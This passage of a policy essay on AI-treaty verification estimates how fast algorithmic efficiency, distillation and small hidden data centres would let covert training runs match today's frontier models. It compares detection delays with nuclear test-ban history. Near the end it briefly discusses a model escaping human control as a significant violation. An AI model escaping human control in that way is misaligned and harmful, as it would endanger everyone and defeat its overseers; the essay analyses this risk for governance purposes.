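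These calculations assume that small runs benefit from new methods as much as large ones, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that small runs may benefit less because some methods help very little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If a hidden run got only half the benefit, measured on a logarithmic scale, its efficiency would improve by about 2.4 times a year instead of six. A run of 10^24 operations would then take about five years to match 10^26.

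### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would help a cheat because the new model benefits from compute that somebody else has already used. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so the sixfold gain does not include distillation. If distillation cut the compute a cheat needed by a further factor of five, to take an illustrative number, it would be about 20 months before a run of 10^24 operations could match one of 10^26.

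A treaty that froze AI development would not prevent this, because the strong models of 2026 would still exist. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep current AI available for use. Their draft bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations, but a site with 100 H100s could perform that many in 12 days. The compute would also be harder to count, because an inspector who saw only the final run would miss the operations used to train the stronger model.

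Distillation probably helps a cheat more with catching up than with getting ahead, because the new model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do. Whether catching up is dangerous depends on what the treaty is supposed to prevent.

### Would progress slow down under a treaty?

The sixfold rate comes from a period when companies were building ever larger data centres, and a treaty would end that growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, because some new methods only emerge at new scales. Researchers also need compute to test which ideas work. The possibility of slower progress is the best reason to doubt the tables above. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, just over half the recent total, but they observed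 those methods while the industry's compute was growing fast.

Some recent evidence points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it going further. If algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, then in about 15 months a training run of 10^24 operations would match one of 10^26 today.

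Outsiders can't check this very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also had plenty of compute for experiments, which a secret project would not. Davidson thinks the findings rule out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but that a compute shortage could still slow it later. A treaty would cause that shortage sooner, so a secret project would probably improve its methods more slowly than sixfold a year, though nobody knows how much more slowly.

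A treaty could also restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose, with interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce the ban. The sixfold gain comes from a whole industry whose members read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. A ban would stop that exchange as well as the work of individual laboratories, so a secret team would have to make its own discoveries. But research is even harder to detect than a small data centre, and if AI systems do most of it, a secret project needs fewer people who might talk. Methods published before the ban would also remain available.

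A proposal known as Plan A takes the opposite approach to research. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the plan's reasoning that governments could safely let developers publish new methods because they would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. The post argues that Anthropic's figures undermine this, since unmonitored chips may already be close to sufficient. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. That is a fair correction, but it makes little difference to the timing. At a sixfold yearly gain, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations would be within reach of a 10^24 run in 3.2 years, compared with 2.6 years for a model that took 10^26.

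### Lowering the limit

Governments could lower the compute limit as methods improve. Baker recommended this in 2023, and Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds after the treaty came into force. Anthropic has made a similar change in its recommendations for domestic regulation. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), it once supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 because the higher figure would miss some capable models.

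To offset a sixfold yearly gain, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 4.6 × 10^21 after three. The three-year limit is below the level under which the draft treaty now leaves training unregulated, and 16 H100s could reach it in about three days. With a twofold yearly gain, the limit would fall only to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years, which is much easier to accept.

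Lowering the limit closes a legal gap but doesn't make small runs easier to find, because a 100-chip site gives off the same heat whatever the treaty forbids. Negotiators of the 1996 test ban also banned explosions too small for their network to detect. They could accept this because designers learned little from such explosions and would still learn little from them ten years later, whereas a hidden training run of a fixed size becomes more useful every year.

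### Chips for running the model

A copied model still needs chips to run. A country that wanted its secret model to do the work of millions of people, or to support its whole army, would need far more chips than it had used for training, and a large undeclared data centre is much easier to find. Running a model at that scale is the closest AI equivalent to the production and deployment that a weapon needs after a test.

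A small site can still run many copies of a model. To produce each token, a short piece of text, a model takes roughly two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers it consists of). For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 1,000 H100s at a tenth of their training speed could produce about 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. That might be enough for a campaign of cyberattacks or for further AI research, though it would not transform an economy.

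The country could also leave the treaty and load the secret model onto its declared data centres. Leland Haworth feared a similar breakout from a test ban, but a country would still have had to turn the results of sudden tests into weapons. An existing model could be running on 100,000 chips within days. A government could even train a model from scratch after leaving, since 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. Inspectors at declared sites would notice at once, but the other side would have very little time to respond.

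### Detecting a run in time to respond

Harold Brown could defend SALT II as adequately verifiable because a new missile took many years to build, which left time to respond. The IAEA has also benefited from slow weapons development. Baker reports that its older inspection system repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities in countries including Iraq, Libya and Syria, but that every one of those weapons programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

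AI development leaves much less room for late discovery. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

That pace is for companies whose compute is growing. If a secret project's compute stayed fixed, and better methods kept producing the same gains, just over half of the companies' progress, its horizon would double about every 6.6 months. The table compares the two cases for different delays between the start of a violation and an effective response.

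| Delay | Growth in time horizon at the 2026 pace | Growth with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 6.6 times |

Past American delays were in this range or longer. The United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests in 1962, about 18 months to notice the radar near Krasnoyarsk, and more than five and a half years to accuse China over Lop Nur. The two sides of an AI agreement could respond faster if they settled in advance what would follow a suspicious finding. But a 1,000-chip site can reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, and governments usually need longer than that to agree on what they have found.

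### What would count as significant?

Nitze put no figure on a "militarily significant" violation, but the IAEA, Baker explains, defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon, and it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting diversions of the most sensitive material. Critics argue that the quantities are two to eight times too high and that some of the inspection intervals are out of date.

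A standard for training runs would need the same three parts, but the quantity would be harder to fix because, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given capability can fall sixfold in a year. Any amount of compute in the standard would have to be given with a date, an assumption about distillation and the capability it was meant to represent.

Companies have begun to discuss limits on capability itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ a great deal in what they can do. Any capability test also requires access to the model,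 which nobody outside a secret project would have.

The capability that matters also depends on which danger governments fear. If they mainly fear that a rival will gain an advantage, a hidden model matters if it lets one side do something that the other can't match or defend against in time. Under a treaty that left existing models in use, a secret model that only equalled them would add little, so the tolerance argument holds until hidden runs produce better ones. On the central estimate, it would be a few years before a run of 10^24 operations could do that, and longer if the treaty slowed research. The injured side could also respond by resuming its own training, much as the United States could have resumed nuclear testing.

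Loss of control is a different kind of danger because a model that escaped human control would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. The other side's lawful models would not offset it, and training a rival model in response could make things worse. Even one such model would be a significant violation, however small the training run that produced it. The response would have to come before the model existed, or at least before anyone copied it widely.

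A government that believed in this danger would have little reason to train the model even if nobody was watching, but one that thought the danger exaggerated would see only the advantage, and its mistake would harm the countries that had complied. Baker and colleagues make the related point that restraint by one side may put it at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce this kind of risk.

Nobody knows how much compute a model of that kind would take, but suppose it would take 10^27 operations with today's methods, ten times the figure for most of the 2026 Claude models. If monitors could rule out only hidden sites above 10,000 H100s, a site just below that size could perform 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the dangerous model would come within that site's reach in about eight months. If monitors could rule out sites above 100 H100s, it would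 take a little over three years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Over ten years, even a twofold yearly gain would reduce the compute needed for the dangerous model by a factor of about 1,000, to 10^24 operations.
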